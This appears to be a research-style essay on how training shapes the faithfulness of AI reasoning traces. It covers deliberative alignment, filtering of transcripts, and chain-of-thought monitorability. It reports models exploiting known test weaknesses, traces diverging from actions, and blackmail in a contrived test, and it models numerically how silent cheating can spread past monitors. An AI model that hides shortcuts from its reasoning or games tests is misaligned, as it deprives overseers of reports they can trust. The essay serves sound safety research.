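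### Pressure that arrives indirectly

Redwood suspected that these accidents mattered less than ordinary training on outputs. A model may not distinguish sharply between its trace and its reply, so training it to write agreeable replies could also make its traces more agreeable. Anthropic described one way this could happen. Mythos Preview's replies to users sometimes included text resembling its private reasoning, and training could act on that text directly.

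A penalty meant only to keep training stable may have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them. The models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. In one run, the researchers penalised the model for moving away from its original output probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its reasoning no longer matched what it did, whereas it did match in a run without the penalty. This is possibly because the original model would rarely have written "I will exploit this weakness", so an honest trace was penalised more heavily than a bland one. But two runs can't show that the penalty caused the difference.

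Later models can also learn from traces that were selected for their appearance. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from previous Claude models, which had learned from earlier ones. Some of those early models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also ran some of the transcripts through filters that could read the traces, similar to the developer's filter in the programming example.

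Filtering such data may not remove the behaviour it targets. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini had acquired from SFT, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples left these traits in place, but having a different teacher model write the responses removed them. So the traits must have been able to pass through other examples that the filter kept. The study concerned a teacher's text, not the student's own, and didn't measure faithfulness. Still, it gives a reason to think that 60 samples without an admission might teach a model something about cheating.

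### Deliberative alignment

Developers sometimes deliberately select traces for how they look. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to follow safety rules. In the first stage, a reasoning model is given a request and the relevant part of a written specification, and it refers to the specification in its trace. A second model, which also has the specification, judges the results and filters out the poor ones. The developers then delete the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the reasoning model on the remaining traces and answers.

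In deliberative alignment, the model writes a trace and answer given the specification s, sampling from p(t,a|s,q), and is then trained without s to lower −log p(t,a|q). STaR's rationalization also trains the model without information it had when writing, but that information is the answer, so the model can write a trace that only justifies it. In deliberative alignment the model still has to decide what to answer, and the trace can be part of how it decides. In one published example, OpenAI's o1 decodes a scrambled message asking for an untraceable way to take payments, checks the request against the policy, and refuses.

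This is an intermediate case, because the model writes its own traces but the developers decide what a good trace looks like. They ask the model to refer to the specification, then discard unsatisfactory samples. A final stage of reinforcement learning uses the judge again, but according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the judge doesn't see the trace at that stage.

According to the post, the method is probably safe. The trace and the answer are both supposed to follow the same specification, so the two training targets shouldn't conflict. Training a model to imitate whole traces also gives it little opportunity to develop a hidden use for them, whereas a reward can reinforce any behaviour that earns it. And teaching a model how to reason about good behaviour may generalise better than penalising each bad thought. OpenAI reports that o1 refused more harmful requests and wrongly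 refused fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o and other models of the time.

Those results show what the model does, but they don't establish whether its trace gives the real reason. A model trained this way might cite a rule on every risky request while something else, such as the word "untraceable", determines the answer. Since the prompt no longer includes the specification, the model has to cite it from memory and could invent a rule that sounds right. Researchers could test for this with a hint test, in which they add an irrelevant cue that changes whether the model refuses, then check whether the trace mentions the cue or only a rule.

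Bronson Schoen, whose comments the post quotes, objects that OpenAI adopted the method without showing that it avoids concealment. He thinks developers need at least one way of detecting misbehaviour that they never train on. If they use the trace to teach good behaviour, clean traces afterwards are weak evidence of good motives. Another commenter reports that versions of o3 from before safety training had fewer strange repetitions in their reasoning, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Safety training may therefore have made the traces harder to read, but this comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible, or that the odd wording hid anything.

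Matt MacDermott uses a numerical example to argue for keeping a test out of training. Suppose 100 ways of training a model produce 10 well-behaved models and 90 bad ones, and a test passes 9 of each. If a developer trains all 100 and discards those that fail, half of the remaining models are well-behaved. If the developer instead trains every model to pass, and passing is easy to fake, the share stays near 10%. By this reasoning, developers lose much less information by using traces to decide whether to release a model than by using them to decide what it learns.

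The strength of the objection to deliberative alignment depends on how much the filter changes the traces. If most traces already reason well about the specification before filtering, the filter removes little, and most of the pressure comes from the original instruction to discuss the specification. That instruction adds a topic to the trace rather than removing one, as a filter against admissions would. But a model could still learn that a good trace discusses rules and leaves out temptations.

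### Selecting silence and writing it

An editor who removes the real reason from a trace produces the same kind of target as a filter that drops admissions. In the programming example, though, the two leave very different training sets:

| What the developer does | Samples kept | Shortcuts among them | Shortcuts admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Drops samples with an admission | 60 | 10 | 0 |
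| Edits the admissions out | 100 | 50 | 0 |

Editing keeps all the cheating and conceals it. It creates 40 examples of silent cheating that the model did not write, whereas the filter can only keep the 10 that the model wrote itself. If the model had admitted every shortcut, the filter would have left no cheating, but the editor would still have produced 50 silent examples. The more often the model admits its shortcuts, the gentler selection is compared with editing.

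Repeated selection can make silent shortcuts common even if they start out rare. Suppose the model hides one shortcut in 1,000, and the developer again keeps samples that pass the tests and have no admission. Shortcuts always pass and honest attempts pass 40% of the time, so the ratio of silent shortcuts to honest solutions starts at 0.001 and is multiplied by 2.5 each round. After eight rounds, silent shortcuts would make up about 60% of the samples. Real reinforcement learning changes a model less neatly, but it can use far more than eight updates.

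How often models can leave something out of their traces therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats their current weakness at this as reassuring, but the weakness may not last. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase models' control over their traces, and that better base models and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a trace. A model with both abilities would produce more samples with such omissions for a filter to keep, and would lose less accuracy by leaving things out.

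Selection can also make traces easier to monitor if it rewards them for what they reveal. *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels for good or bad behaviour. The paper tests this on models whose traces had become harder to monitor through training to write shorter traces, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in all three cases, so at least some of the damage from selecting traces for their appearance can be repaired.
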